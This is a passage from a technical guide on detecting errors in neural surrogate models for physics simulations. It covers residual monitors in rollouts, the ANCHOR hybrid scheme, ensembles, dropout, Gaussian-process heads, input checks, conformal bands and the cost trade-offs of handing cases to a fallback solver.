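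A high alarm rate alone isn't a good reason to raise the limit, because recalibrating on recent residuals would bring the rate back to 10% even if the predictions had become much worse. It is safer to run the solver on a sample of recent cases first. If the surrogate's errors on these cases are still acceptable, the change has probably raised only the residual floor, as a coarser mesh would, and a new limit is appropriate. If the errors have grown, the engineer should keep the current limit and use the new reference solutions to refit the error band or retrain the surrogate.

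## Monitoring forecasts that feed on their own output

A rollout is a forecast that a surrogate makes step by step, using each prediction as the input for the next. The residual of one step measures the new error that step adds, but the user cares about the error that has built up since the start. If the surrogate takes a correct step from a state that is already wrong, the residual of that step is zero. A monitor can estimate the accumulated error by combining the residuals of many steps, but this works well only in systems that damp old errors.

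### New errors and inherited errors

Suppose a metal block is 100 degrees warmer than the room and loses 10% of that difference in each step, so the true difference after the next step is 90 degrees. A surrogate has drifted to 110 and now predicts 100. A correct step from 110 would give 99, so the surrogate's new error is 1 degree. The other 9 degrees of its 10-degree error come from the earlier drift.

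Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, write this split as

eₖ₊₁ = (x̂ₖ₊₁ − F(x̂ₖ)) + (F(x̂ₖ) − xₖ₊₁)

where F is one step of the trusted solver. The first bracket is the local error (1 degree) and the second is the inherited error (9 degrees). They obtained the local error by running the solver for one step from every predicted state. A step's residual approximates the local error divided by the length of the step, and computing it doesn't require running the solver.

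As in the earlier bounds for systems that evolve, the error inherited from earlier steps can shrink or grow. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) shows that the accumulated error after a step is at most the local error plus L times the previous accumulated error, where L is the largest factor by which one true step can multiply the difference between two states. If the local error is 1 at every step, the bound after 100 steps is about 10 for L = 0.9 and 138,000 for L = 1.1.

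The size of the residual also does not indicate the sign of the local errors. If the surrogate for the metal block errs by +1 degree at every step, its total error settles at 10 degrees, but if the local errors alternate between +1 and -1 degree, the size of the total error settles at about half a degree.

A similar calculation can be done before deployment, using local errors measured from true states and replacing L with the stretching factor of the learned step. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) predicts error growth from the largest eigenvalue of that step's derivative, without running a forecast. This can help in choosing a surrogate, but it doesn't show when a particular rollout has gone wrong.

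Local errors can give an earlier warning than accumulated error. Li, Song and colleagues tested networks on a chaotic, continually stirred flow. One network, a Fourier neural operator, had the lowest accumulated error over the first 100 steps, but some of its rollouts blew up after step 140. In the worst group, 50 of 256 rollouts from nearly identical starting states blew up. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 had almost the same accumulated errors as the stable rollouts but consistently higher local errors.

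But local errors are a poor way to choose between surrogates. In the same study, a network that took one past state as input had larger local errors than a version that took four, but it accumulated less error from almost every starting state. *Transolver-σ* (Shangguan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, of two networks, the one that was more accurate over a single step was less accurate later in the rollout.

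### ANCHOR step by step

Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, combine a surrogate with a numerical solver and use a moving average of the residual to decide when to switch. Their surrogates predict how fast each value is changing, and a standard time-stepping formula then advances the state. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the residual. In their analysis, this is the rate of change that the network predicts minus the rate that the equation gives for the same state.
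2. Divide the size of the residual by the size of the solution. Without this, the residual would shrink as the solution dies away, even if the relative error were growing.
3. Update the moving average η, using the normalised residual r̂ and a weight a between 0 and 1: η_new = a r̂ + (1 − a) η_old.
4. Compare η with the threshold u₀ exp(−u₀) exp(−γt), where u₀ is the largest absolute value in the initial state and γ sets how fast the threshold falls.
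5. If η is above the threshold, hand the current state to the solver for a fixed number of steps, such as 10. The surrogate then resumes from the solver's last state.

For example, suppose that a is 0.1, the normalised residual is always 0.02 and the average starts at zero:

| Step | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0020 | 0.0038 |
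| 3 | 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| 10 | 0.02 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) | 0.0130 |
| 50 | 0.02 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) | 0.0199 |

In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, the threshold started at 0.12 with γ = 2, and each step advanced the time by 0.01. With those settings, the threshold would fall below the average at step 90 and the solver would take over, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.12 would never trigger a handover in this example. If the monitor keeps updating during ten solver steps with a residual near zero, the average drops by 65%, to 0.0070.

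The paper describes t in the threshold formula as the time step, but it can't be the step number, because with γ = 2 the threshold would fall by 86% at every step. The threshold's starting value, u₀ exp(−u₀), depends on the units. It is 0.37 for a top speed of 1 metre per second but about 4 × 10⁻⁴² for the same flow in centimetres per second, although the normalised residual is unchanged. Setting the starting value from test rollouts is safer than copying the formula.

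### Why the average can stand in for the error

Roy and colleagues justify the average by analysing heat conduction, which smooths out errors at some rate λ. If R is the size of the residual and Δt is the length of a step, the error and the average follow similar rules:

- error: e_new ≤ (1 − λΔt) e_old + Δt R
- average: η_new = (1 − a) η_old + a r̂

The error bound and the running average of the residual both lose a fixed fraction of their old value at each step and gain a multiple of the new residual. If the residual stays constant, the bound settles at R/λ, where λ is the damping rate, and the average η settles at r̂. For a solution of size about 1, R and r̂ are nearly equal, so the error is roughly η/λ. An average of 0.02 and a damping rate of 0.4 give an error of about 0.05.

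The two rules match exactly when a = λΔt and the solution has size 1. If a is 0.1 but λΔt is only 0.01, then after 50 steps the average is close to its final value, while the limit on the error has reached only 39% of its own. Ten solver steps then cut the average by 65% but the error by only about 10%, so the average greatly overstates the recovery.

The estimate η/λ is also not a guarantee, because an average residual of 0.02 with a = 0.1 is compatible with a latest residual as high as 0.2. Roy and colleagues account for this in their appendix by also dividing the limit by a. In the example above, this raises the limit on the error from 0.05 to 0.5. With a = 0.001, the limit would be 50.

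Even heat conduction doesn't damp a uniform temperature offset if no heat can escape. If the network's rates are too high by 0.1 degrees per unit of time everywhere, the whole field is 1 degree too warm after 10 units, and the solver preserves that offset when it takes over. The average levels off, so it doesn't show that the total is growing.

Comparing the total heat with its starting value would reveal the offset, because it measures accumulated error directly. Nguyen and Sandfeld track such totals over 100-step rollouts, including the mass of a substance carried by a flow and the kinetic energy of a stirred fluid. The check is simplest when the total should stay constant or follow a known law.

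### Waves, chaos and slow drift

In a wave that travels without losing energy, λ is zero and the estimate η/λ has no finite value. Suppose a surrogate moves the earlier wave round its loop 1% too fast. The normalised residual is 0.01 at every step, so the average settles at 0.01. But the predicted wave gets steadily further ahead of the true one, and the error grows from 10% of the wave's size after 10 units of time to 96% after 100. Handing over to a solver doesn't correct this error, because the solver moves the wave at the right speed but starts from the wrong position.

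In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so even a perfect solver amplifies an error in its starting state. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) notes that training can trade one-step accuracy for slower error growth, but can't remove geometric growth when the true system is chaotic. In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, Duraisamy (2026) gives an error-doubling time of two to three days for models of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error in the starting state would grow by a factor of 10 to 32 over ten days of exact simulation.

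Duraisamy still recommends alternating between a surrogate and a solver, because the solver restores fine detail that networks tend to blur. This could slow error growth. In tests on a chaotic one-dimensional equation, errors grew a few times faster than chaos alone would explain, so the surrogates caused part of the growth. But the solver can't move a misplaced storm back to the right place. That requires new observations, or rerunning the solver from a state saved before the drift began. Roy and colleagues restrict ANCHOR to systems that damp errors, and leave chaotic and wave-like systems to future work.

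Slow drift can persist even when the solver handles almost every grid cell. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, simulated a collapsing star and used a network for one part of the calculation. Their alarm measured how far each input was from the training data and sent cells with unusual inputs to the exact solver. In one run, the solver handled 99.88% of cells and the simulation never crashed. After 6,000 steps, however, the central density was 19.9% lower than in a solver-only run. The difference had grown almost linearly, which fits their finding that the network's small errors tended to be in the same direction.

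One alarm detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.996, but small accumulating errors with an AUROC of only 0.66. A residual might do better, since the alarm looked only at inputs, but any threshold high enough to ignore small errors at each step will also ignore their sum. A network that crashed the simulation after about 557 steps still crashed it when researchers inserted one exact solver step after every 50.

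### Results for the moving average

Roy and colleagues tested ANCHOR on six equations. In one rollout of the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, the true relative error over time had a correlation of 0.997 with the moving average, 0.910 with the normalised residual and 0.744 with the raw residual. Both residuals fell at first, while the error was already rising.

These correlations may overstate how informative the average is, because any signal that rises steadily will correlate strongly with a steadily rising error. If the error grows with the square of time, elapsed time alone has a correlation of 0.97 with it. A high correlation within one rollout therefore doesn't show that the average can identify the worst of several rollouts, or that a given average always corresponds to the same error.

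They also compared a fixed threshold of 0.12 with one that started at 0.12 and decayed. With the fixed threshold, the solver intervened too late or too little towards the end, and the error reached higher peaks. But the decaying threshold was stricter at every moment after the start, so it should have reduced the error somewhat anyway. Comparing it with a lower fixed threshold that triggered the same number of solver steps would show whether the decay itself helps.

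The table gives computing times in seconds for one test case of each equation. The Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations describe materials that separate into two phases.

| Problem | Solver alone | Surrogate alone | Hybrid | Hybrid time as share of solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 1D | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 147% |
| Burgers, 2D | 7.86 | 0.14 | 4.84 | 62% |
| Allen–Cahn, 2D | 3.22 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 32% |
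| Cahn–Hilliard, 2D | 12.4 | 0.38 | 8.87 | 71% |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 1,488 | 0.90 | 817 | 55% |
| Heat, 3D | 2.74 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 40% |

The one-dimensional solver is so fast that the hybrid took longer than the solver alone. In the Navier–Stokes case, the surrogate alone would have been more than 1,600 times faster than the solver, but the hybrid was only 1.8 times faster. The surrogate and the residual calculation together take about one second, so nearly all of the hybrid's 817 seconds went to solver steps.

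The effect of handovers also depended on what the surrogate predicts. Handovers kept the error within limits for networks that predict rates of change. For networks that predict the next state directly, they reduced the error but didn't stop it from growing. The monitor still seemed accurate for one such network on the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, where the average had a correlation of 0.995 with the error, but an accurate monitor is of limited use if the surrogate drifts again as soon as it resumes.

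### Tuning the weight, threshold and handover

Tuning requires some complete rollouts with reference solutions. It is best to run the surrogate without handovers at first and record the normalised residual and true error at every step.

The usual check of the residual floor on reference solutions is especially important here, because surrogates often take much longer steps than solvers. Suppose the true solution decays at a rate of 10 per unit of time and the surrogate's step is 0.01. If the code compares the change over a step with the equation's rate at the start of the step, the exact solution has a normalised residual of 0.48. Using the average of the rates at the start and end reduces this to 0.008.

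The recorded residuals are enough to recalculate the average for many values of the weight a, without rerunning anything. The natural starting point is λΔt, but Roy and colleagues often got higher correlations with smaller weights. For a network that predicts the next state of the two-dimensional Burgers' equation, the correlation rose from 0.653 at a = 0.1 to 0.994 at a = 0.001. For one that predicts rates, the correlation peaked at 0.990 at a = 0.01 and fell to 0.961 at a = 0.001.

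Small weights probably succeed because the tests use relative error. When a solution decays about as fast as its error, the relative error hardly shrinks and behaves like a running total, as does an average with a very small weight. But such an average settles slowly. With a = 0.001 and a constant residual of 0.02, it reaches only 0.0019 after 100 steps, so η/λ would be far too low and the threshold has to be much lower too.

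The earlier method for limiting missed errors, which calibrates only on bad cases, can set the threshold, provided the average rises steadily. Each rollout whose error exceeds the tolerance counts as one case, and its value is the average at the moment the error first does so.

Raising γ makes the threshold fall faster, which usually reduces the error but requires more solver steps. In the Navier–Stokes tests with a rate-predicting network, raising γ from 1 to 20 increased the reduction in error from 67% to 91%, and the number of handovers from two to four. But for the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, raising γ from 1 to 3 reduced the number of handovers from three to one. In two other tests the error fell although the solver was apparently never called, so small differences in these results mean little.

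A handover of M solver steps multiplies the damped part of the error by (1 − λΔt)ᴹ. Halving it takes 7 steps if λΔt is 0.1, but 69 steps if λΔt is 0.01. If the surrogate typically runs for 30 steps between handovers of 10 steps, the solver computes a quarter of all steps, so the hybrid can be at most four times as fast as the solver alone.

The next step is to repeat the test with handovers switched on, since the surrogate now resumes from states that the solver has partly corrected. A bad choice usually shows up in a plot of the error, the average and the solver periods over time:

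| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Weight a | The average responds late to a sudden failure, or stays high after a handover and triggers another at once | Single noisy residuals trigger handovers, or the average falls much faster than the error during a handover |
| Threshold | The solver runs most of the time although the error is small | The error passes the tolerance before the first handover |
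| Decay rate γ | Errors late in the rollout grow without an alarm | The solver handles the end of every rollout, whatever the error |
| Handover length | The error is back at its old level after a few surrogate steps | The error stops falling long before the solver period ends |

The tuned monitor should also beat a schedule that uses the same number of solver steps at regular intervals. If it doesn't, the residual adds nothing to the decision about when to call the solver. *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar comparison into training, though without a residual. It trains a second network to decide when to call the solver, and rewards that network for a lower error than the same number of randomly timed calls would give. On 20-step flow rollouts, the network called the solver for about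 30% of steps and reduced the cumulative squared error from 0.312 to 0.164. Training the network took 400 extra simulated rollouts, whereas a moving average needs only enough rollouts to set its weight and threshold.

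## Comparing the residual with ensembles and other uncertainty methods

The residual measures how badly a prediction violates an equation. Most other run-time checks measure either how much the predictions of different networks disagree or how far the input lies from the training data. In a test on 200 wing sections, the residual found the worst predictions nearly as well as the disagreement among five networks did, with about 1/9,000 of the computation. Combining the two worked slightly better than either alone.

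### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. At run time, every network predicts the same case. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation, or ensemble spread, measures the uncertainty. The method needs no equation and no change to the network's design, but five networks require five training runs and five passes per prediction.

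The spread covers only part of the error. Suppose the true lift is 1.0 and three networks predict 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The average is wrong by 0.5, but the spread is only 0.08. In general, if eᵢ is the error of one member and ē is the error of the average prediction, then

average of eᵢ² = ē² + spread²

An error that all the members share adds to ē but not to the spread. Shared errors are common because the members learn from the same data. For example, if none of the training wings had separated flow, every member may predict that the air stays attached.

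The same equation can be used to estimate how much of an ensemble's error its members share. Chin trained five networks on steady heat conduction. Their mean error was about 4.37%, and averaging their predictions reduced it only to 4.17%, whereas independent errors would have fallen to about 2%. From the equation, the spread of the predictions is roughly 1.3%, so a band extending two spreads either side of the average prediction covers ±2.6%, well short of the typical error. This fits Chin's finding that such a band contained the true temperature at only 52% of points, even though the test inputs resembled the training data.

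The five wing networks that Jabbary and Ghanavati trained shared less of their error. The squared error in pressure was 644 for a single network and 440 for the average of the five, which implies that the predictions had a spread of about 14 around their average and that the average had an error of about 21.

An ensemble's spread may not grow on unfamiliar inputs. NVIDIA points out that the spread is calculated without reference to the training inputs, so it can stay narrow on an input unlike any of them. Averaging the networks' predictions can also stop improving accuracy. When Gopakumar and colleagues tested surrogates for magnetised plasma on shifted starting states, the ensemble's squared error was about seven times a single network's.

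Some kinds of ensemble take less compute. A checkpoint ensemble uses the last few saved copies of a network from one training run, so it requires no extra training. But these copies are very similar, so their predictions differ less without being any more accurate. Another kind runs one network on several meshes of the same shape, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to the mesh.

### Dropout sampling

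Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If engineers leave it on at run time, each pass gives a slightly different prediction, and the spread over 20 to 30 passes is used as an estimate of the uncertainty. This method needs only one trained network, but every prediction requires multiple passes. The dropout rate largely determines the size of the spread, so choosing the rate by hand makes the error bars arbitrary. NVIDIA's software offers a version that learns the rate during training.

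Most software turns dropout off when a network leaves training mode. Unless the programmer turns it back on, every pass gives the same output and the spread is zero, with no error message.

Even with dropout on, the passes may barely differ, as with the Transolver network whose calibrated band had almost the same width everywhere. Jabbary and Ghanavati also measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage over a range of coverage levels. The gap was about 0.31 for that band and 0.074 for the band from five networks.

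Dropout was also poor at detecting bad predictions in a wave test by Raonić and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.64 with two passes but 0.53, close to chance, with 32. More passes should give a steadier estimate of the spread, so the drop suggests that the spread was only weakly related to the error. A variant that adapts the dropout rates to each input reached 0.82.

### Gaussian-process heads

A Gaussian process makes predictions from an input's similarity to stored reference points. A Gaussian-process head replaces the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, its features, and the head compares these with reference points in the same feature space. With one reference point and no noise, a common version gives

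variance = s² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where d is the distance to the reference point, s² is the largest possible variance and ℓ is a length scale learned in training. The variance is zero at the reference point, 63% of its maximum at a distance of ℓ, and 98% at 2ℓ. It therefore rises as inputs become less familiar, which ensemble spread need not do. But it then levels off, so an input at 10ℓ gets about the same variance as one at 2ℓ even if its error is far larger.

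The head returns a prediction and its variance in one pass, but it is difficult to train because mistakes can make the variance collapse or grow without limit. The distance d also depends on the quality of the features. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar shape nearly the same features as a familiar one, both d and the variance are small. NVIDIA warns against dividing each feature vector by its length, a common way to put features on one scale, because an unusual length is often the strongest sign of an unusual input.

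In NVIDIA's example, a network trained only on fastback cars gave low variance for notchbacks, which have a similar shape, and the highest variance around the long roof and tailgate of estate cars. The example does not compare the variance with the true error, so it is evidence that the head detects unfamiliar shapes, but not that it detects bad predictions.

A scalar version of the head predicts a single quantity, such as drag, together with its variance. This avoids adding up uncertainties over the surface, which requires knowing how the errors are correlated. If drag is the sum of contributions from 100 patches, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 when the patch errors are independent and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Errors on neighbouring patches usually rise and fall together, so assuming independence gives an interval that is too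 narrow. The scalar head learns the variance directly from drag values, but it can't show which part of the car is uncertain.

### Checks on the input alone

NVIDIA's geometry check, described earlier, needs only the shape files, works with any surrogate and runs before the prediction. Its 22 measurements include position, orientation and size, so it can catch a familiar car entered in the wrong units or facing the wrong way. It may miss small surface details, which barely change these measurements.

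The embedded guard works inside the network instead. During training it stores a feature summary of each shape, and at run time it calculates the average distance from the new shape's summary to the ten nearest stored ones. By default it warns if this average exceeds 1.5 times the 99th percentile of the same distance among the training shapes. Engineers have to switch the guard on before training, and so far NVIDIA has built it only into its GeoTransolver network. The guard also checks the range of inputs such as inlet speed, but it checks each input separately, so it can miss an unfamiliar combination, such as the highest speed with the thinnest wing.

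All these checks detect unfamiliarity rather than error, so they would also flag the new shapes that the ISLA network handled well. They can also miss bad predictions on familiar inputs. Raonić and colleagues trained a surrogate on a mixture of flows, including one family whose starting states were sums of sine waves. The surrogate predicted these chaotic flows badly, even though it had trained on them. A score based on the input alone rated this family as the most familiar. Over the whole mixture, that score sorted 40% of cases correctly, compared with 95% for a score that also used the prediction.

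### Scoring the input and prediction together

The better score comes from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Raonić and colleagues trained one on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. At run time they pair the new input x with the surrogate's prediction ŷ and calculate how probable the pair is:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

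The term log p(x) is low for unfamiliar inputs. The term log p(ŷ | x) is low if inputs like x rarely lead to outputs like ŷ, or if many different outputs are about equally probable, as in a chaotic flow.

This method needs no equation. In one test, Raonić and colleagues trained a surrogate to forecast humidity over South America and then tried it on other continents. They counted a prediction as bad if its error exceeded 95% of the errors on a sample of training cases. The AUROC for detecting bad predictions was 0.99 for humidity, 0.99 for the mixture of flows, 0.94 for waves and 0.81 for outlining tumours in brain scans. In the separate wave test, the method reached 0.955, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for dropout. Scoring a case takes 0.02 to 0.2 seconds, but engineers first have to train the diffusion model.

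Some of these results probably overstate how well the method works. The test sets pool easy and hard families of cases, so a high AUROC may mostly reflect differences between families. For the mixture of flows, the researchers left out the sine-wave family when they set the thresholds because its errors were large, and a user would have to know about those errors in advance. They didn't test a residual, so it is unclear which method would have worked better on the waves and flows. The diffusion model learns from old cases, so, like the residual, it can't detect an unrecorded change in the physics.

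### Conformal bands are not a rival signal

Conformal prediction is a calibration step that turns an existing score into a threshold or band with a chosen coverage, though comparisons often list it alongside ensembles and dropout. In Chin's results, a band of two dropout spreads either side of the prediction covered 77% of points. Keeping the same dropout spread but replacing the factor of two with one calculated from held-out cases raised coverage to 89%.

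Multiplying every spread by the same number doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. The dropout spread also added little to the coverage. Chin's band without it covered 88.9% of points. The spread changed where the band was wide or narrow, but both calibrated bands had an average width of 0.019.

Calibration also can't fix a spread that grows too slowly under a distribution shift. To measure this, NVIDIA recommends dividing the growth in uncertainty by the growth in error. If a shift doubles the spread while errors grow fourfold, the ratio is 0.5, and multiplying all the spreads by a constant doesn't change it.

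### Residual and ensemble on the same 200 cases

Jabbary and Ghanavati compared the residual with ensemble spread, using the averaged predictions of five Transolver networks on 200 familiar wing sections. The residual identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of 0.871, and the spread did so with 0.894. Merging the case rankings from the two scores gave 0.905.

The worst tenth contains only 20 cases, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. The order of the three scores could easily be different on another 200 wings, but all three are far better than chance.

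They also measured how much rejecting the most suspicious 10% of cases lowered the average error of the rest. Rejecting the 20 cases with the largest true errors would give the largest possible reduction. The merged score lowered the average error from 0.40% to 0.35%, about 91% of that maximum. The residual alone achieved about 67%, and rejecting cases at random would give no reduction on average.

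The residual check and error band took 1.13 milliseconds, or 0.03% of the 3.8 seconds that the surrogate needed for a prediction and its correction. Running an ensemble of five networks took 10.1 seconds, or 265% of that time. Since one of the five has to run anyway, the ensemble adds about 8 seconds, or 210%.

These percentages are relative to the surrogate's own running time. The extra 8 seconds is only about 0.5% of the conventional solver's 25 minutes, and less if the solver's 16 processor cores are counted. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions with a 10% alarm rate, the job took about 43 hours, nearly all of it for solver runs. An ensemble would add a little over two hours. If it prevented six needless solver runs, it would save more running time than it added, though not necessarily enough to cover the four extra training runs. The extra 8 seconds per prediction matters much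 more in a quick search through thousands of designs with few solver runs.

The residual behind the 67% figure came from the average of five networks, so the figure doesn't quite show how well the residual works for a surrogate without an ensemble. But the residual's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.91 on single Transolver networks with a corrector, so it probably works about as well without the averaging.

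### From five networks to two

Jabbary and Ghanavati repeated the analysis with every group of two to five of these networks. The table gives the factor by which calibration multiplied the spread in pressure to reach 90% coverage, and the average gap between nominal and actual coverage.

| Networks | Multiplier | Average coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.35 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 3.74 | 0.113 |
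| 2 | 9.98 | 0.199 |

Two networks often give nearly the same value in a cell by chance, even when both are wrong. Calibration needs a large multiplier to cover the errors in those cells, which makes the band far too wide wherever the predictions differ.

The number of networks in the group hardly affected the ranking of whole cases. The AUROC of the merged score stayed between 0.905 and 0.912, probably because averaging the spread over thousands of cells removes most of the chance agreement. Two networks may therefore be enough for an alarm on whole predictions, with extra computation equal to about 54% of the surrogate's run. A band that varies usefully across the flow needs four or five networks. All the groups came from the same five networks, so a fresh set could give somewhat different numbers.

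### Coverage after a shift

Gopakumar and colleagues also tested several other uncertainty methods on shifted starting states, with the same 95% target. One was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and samples from those ranges at run time. The table shows the share of true values inside each method's uncalibrated band, first on familiar inputs and then on shifted ones.

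| Method | Waves | Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | Magnetised plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 97% → 90% | 82% → 44% | 41% → 17% |
| Deep ensemble | 98% → 83% | 91% → 31% | 78% → 40% |
| Bayesian network | 97% → 92% | 90% → 85% | 90% → 62% |

For fluid flow, the ensemble's typical error grew about 5.5 times after the shift, and its coverage fell from 91% to 31%. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, this drop means that the spread grew only about 1.3 times. The ratio of spread growth to error growth is then about 0.23, so the band became far too narrow for the larger errors.

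The Bayesian network looks much better on the same problem, but this is because its wide uncertainty band suited its poor predictions on both familiar and shifted inputs. Its squared error on familiar inputs was already about 66 times that of an ordinary network, and the shift hardly increased it.

In the same comparison, the residual method has 95.6% coverage on shifted flows and the ensemble has 31%, but the two figures measure different things. The ensemble's figure is the share of true values that fall inside a band around the prediction, while the residual method's is the share of residuals that fall inside their own limits.

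The calibration also differed. The residual limits were probably set using shifted inputs, as explained earlier, while the ensemble's band was not calibrated. A conformal band around the prediction covered 95.5% of the true values in the same test, but it was probably calibrated on shifted inputs too. A fairer test would set the residual and ensemble alarms on familiar inputs, then count how many bad predictions each one catches after the shift.

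The residual method took 134 seconds on the flow problem, compared with 147 for the ensemble, and about twice as long as the ensemble on the plasma problem. But its times include calibration, which an engineer does only once, whereas an ensemble needs extra passes for every prediction. Training the flow ensemble took about 16 hours, compared with about 3.4 for a single network.

### One input with conflicting signals

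Suppose a team has trained five networks on plain wings, and an engineer asks them for the lift of a wing with its flap lowered. The networks predict lift coefficients of 1.49, 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Signal | Value for this wing | Limit | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape measurements | More unusual than 99.95% of training shapes | 99.9% | Yes |
| Distance in feature space | 0.9 | 1.5 | No |
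| Ensemble spread in lift | 0.014 | 0.03 | No |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.4 | Yes |

The shape check and the feature-space check give different results. The flap clearly changes the wing's measurements, but the network's features still resemble those of a plain wing. This suggests that the network has lost some of the information about the flap, which is a concern if the flap strongly affects the flow.

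The shape is unfamiliar, but the five networks make almost the same prediction. They may all be handling it well or all making the same mistake, and the spread doesn't show which. With a multiplier of 2.35, the band would be 1.51 ± 0.03, which looks precise in either case.

The high residual makes a shared mistake more likely, because the predicted flow violates the equations by much more than usual. But the grid may not resolve the flap's sharp corners well, so even the correct flow could leave a high residual there. The grid is the more likely cause if the high values are confined to a few cells at the corners, while a wrong flow is more likely if they extend well away from the wing.

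Suppose the solver then gives a lift of 1.20. The air separates from the flap, which didn't happen on any of the training wings, and all five networks predicted attached flow. The error is 0.31, about ten times the half-width of the band.

A high spread with a low residual would instead suggest that the networks predict different flows that each nearly satisfy the equations. Near a stall, for example, a small change in wind angle decides whether the air stays attached, so some networks may predict attached flow and others separated flow, though at most one is right. It helps to compute the residual for each network separately, because the average of two valid flows is usually not a valid flow and may have a high residual.

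### Matching the method to the situation

When an equation is available and there is enough compute to train a second network, the residual and the spread between two networks' predictions are a sensible pair to try first, because they tend to miss different errors. An input check adds little computation and can catch mistakes in the input file before the surrogate runs. The table lists starting points for cases with tighter constraints.

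| Situation | Where to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No known equation | Ensemble spread, or a joint score for input and prediction if training a diffusion model is practical. A soft checksum takes less computation. | Networks can share an error, and a learned score depends on its training data |
| No reference data, as with a surrogate bought from someone else | The residual, with a limit based on its values for ordinary inputs | The limit shows how unusual a residual is, not how large the error is |
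| Tight time budget | The residual and an input check, or a Gaussian-process head if the team can retrain the network | The residual has null modes, and the head is hard to train |
| Interval on one quantity, such as drag | A conformal band fitted to errors in that quantity, with its width scaled by the ensemble spread or a scalar Gaussian-process head | It needs reference solutions, and coverage can fail after a shift |

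## Deciding what to do when the alarm fires

When the alarm goes off, the user can withhold the prediction, run the fallback solver or try to correct the prediction. In each case, the user can also log the input for retraining. The fallback solver is the safest choice, but it takes up most of the computing time even when alarms are rare. Correction can be much faster and works well when the reference solution nearly satisfies the monitored equation. Otherwise, it can make an acceptable prediction worse.

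| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | The user can do without it, as in a search over thousands of shapes | The search loses its most unusual designs, which may include the best ones |
| Run the fallback solver | The user needs the answer and can wait | Solver time limits the overall speed-up |
| Correct the prediction | The correction has reduced errors on similar held-out cases | The residual can fall while the error rises |
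| Log the case for retraining | Similar cases are likely to come up again | It doesn't help with the current prediction |

A rollout can't skip a step, so withholding a prediction ends the forecast. ANCHOR instead switches to the solver for a few steps. For steady flows, Jabbary and Ghanavati designed their system to send only the doubtful region to a solver, though their released software doesn't yet run a solver. A regional solve would take its boundary values from the surrogate, so errors outside the region could affect the solution inside it.

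### When the surrogate stops paying off

The solver runs that provide the training data belong in the cost. Jabbary and Ghanavati's 1,000 wing simulations took about 25 minutes each, and a prediction takes 5.24 seconds, or 0.35% of a solver run. For N predictions with an alarm rate a, the surrogate therefore needs the equivalent of 1,000 + aN + 0.0035N solver runs, while solving every case needs N. The surrogate saves time only if

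a < 1 − 0.0035 − 1,000/N

| Predictions needed | Solver for every case | Surrogate with a 10% alarm rate | Break-even alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 417 hours | 460 hours | None, because the surrogate always takes longer |
| 1,200 | 500 hours | 468 hours | 16% |
| 2,000 | 833 hours | 503 hours | 50% |
| 10,000 | 4,167 hours | 848 hours | 90% |

These figures leave out the time to train the network and the effect of missed errors, which can be larger. If 1% of predictions are missed errors and each wastes the equivalent of 50 solver runs, the break-even alarm rate falls by 50 percentage points. The surrogate then saves no computing time over 2,000 predictions, whatever the alarm rate, and over 10,000 it saves time only if the alarm rate is below about 40%. A team that can reuse existing simulations needs fewer new solver runs for training, so its break-even rate is higher.

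### Starting the solver from the prediction

A rejected prediction may still be a good starting point for the solver. For nonlinear flow through porous ground, *Operator Learning on the Data-Driven Multiscale Space for Nonlinear Flow* (2026) starts from the prediction, fixes the equation's coefficients at their values for the current state, solves the resulting linear system approximately, and repeats the last two steps a few times. If each linear system were solved exactly, this would be the solver's usual iteration with a better first guess.

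The saving depends on how fast the iteration converges. For example, the equation (2 + u)u = 3 has the positive solution u = 1, and each round of the iteration replaces u with 3/(2 + u). Starting from 0 gives 1.5, 0.857 and 1.05, while starting from a prediction of 1.1 gives 0.968, 1.011 and 0.996. Each round cuts the error to about a third, so a first guess with a tenth of the error saves about two rounds. A bad first guess wastes time but doesn't affect the accuracy if the solver runs to its normal stopping point and converges to the right solution.

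### Solving for the correction

Most direct corrections use a linear approximation. Let R(û) be the residual of the prediction, and let L be the linearised operator, here evaluated at the prediction. The correction c solves

L c = −R(û)

and the corrected prediction is û + c. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) uses the same equation to estimate a neural operator's error. The corrected prediction is a higher-order approximation to the solution, but only if the original prediction is already close and L has an inverse.

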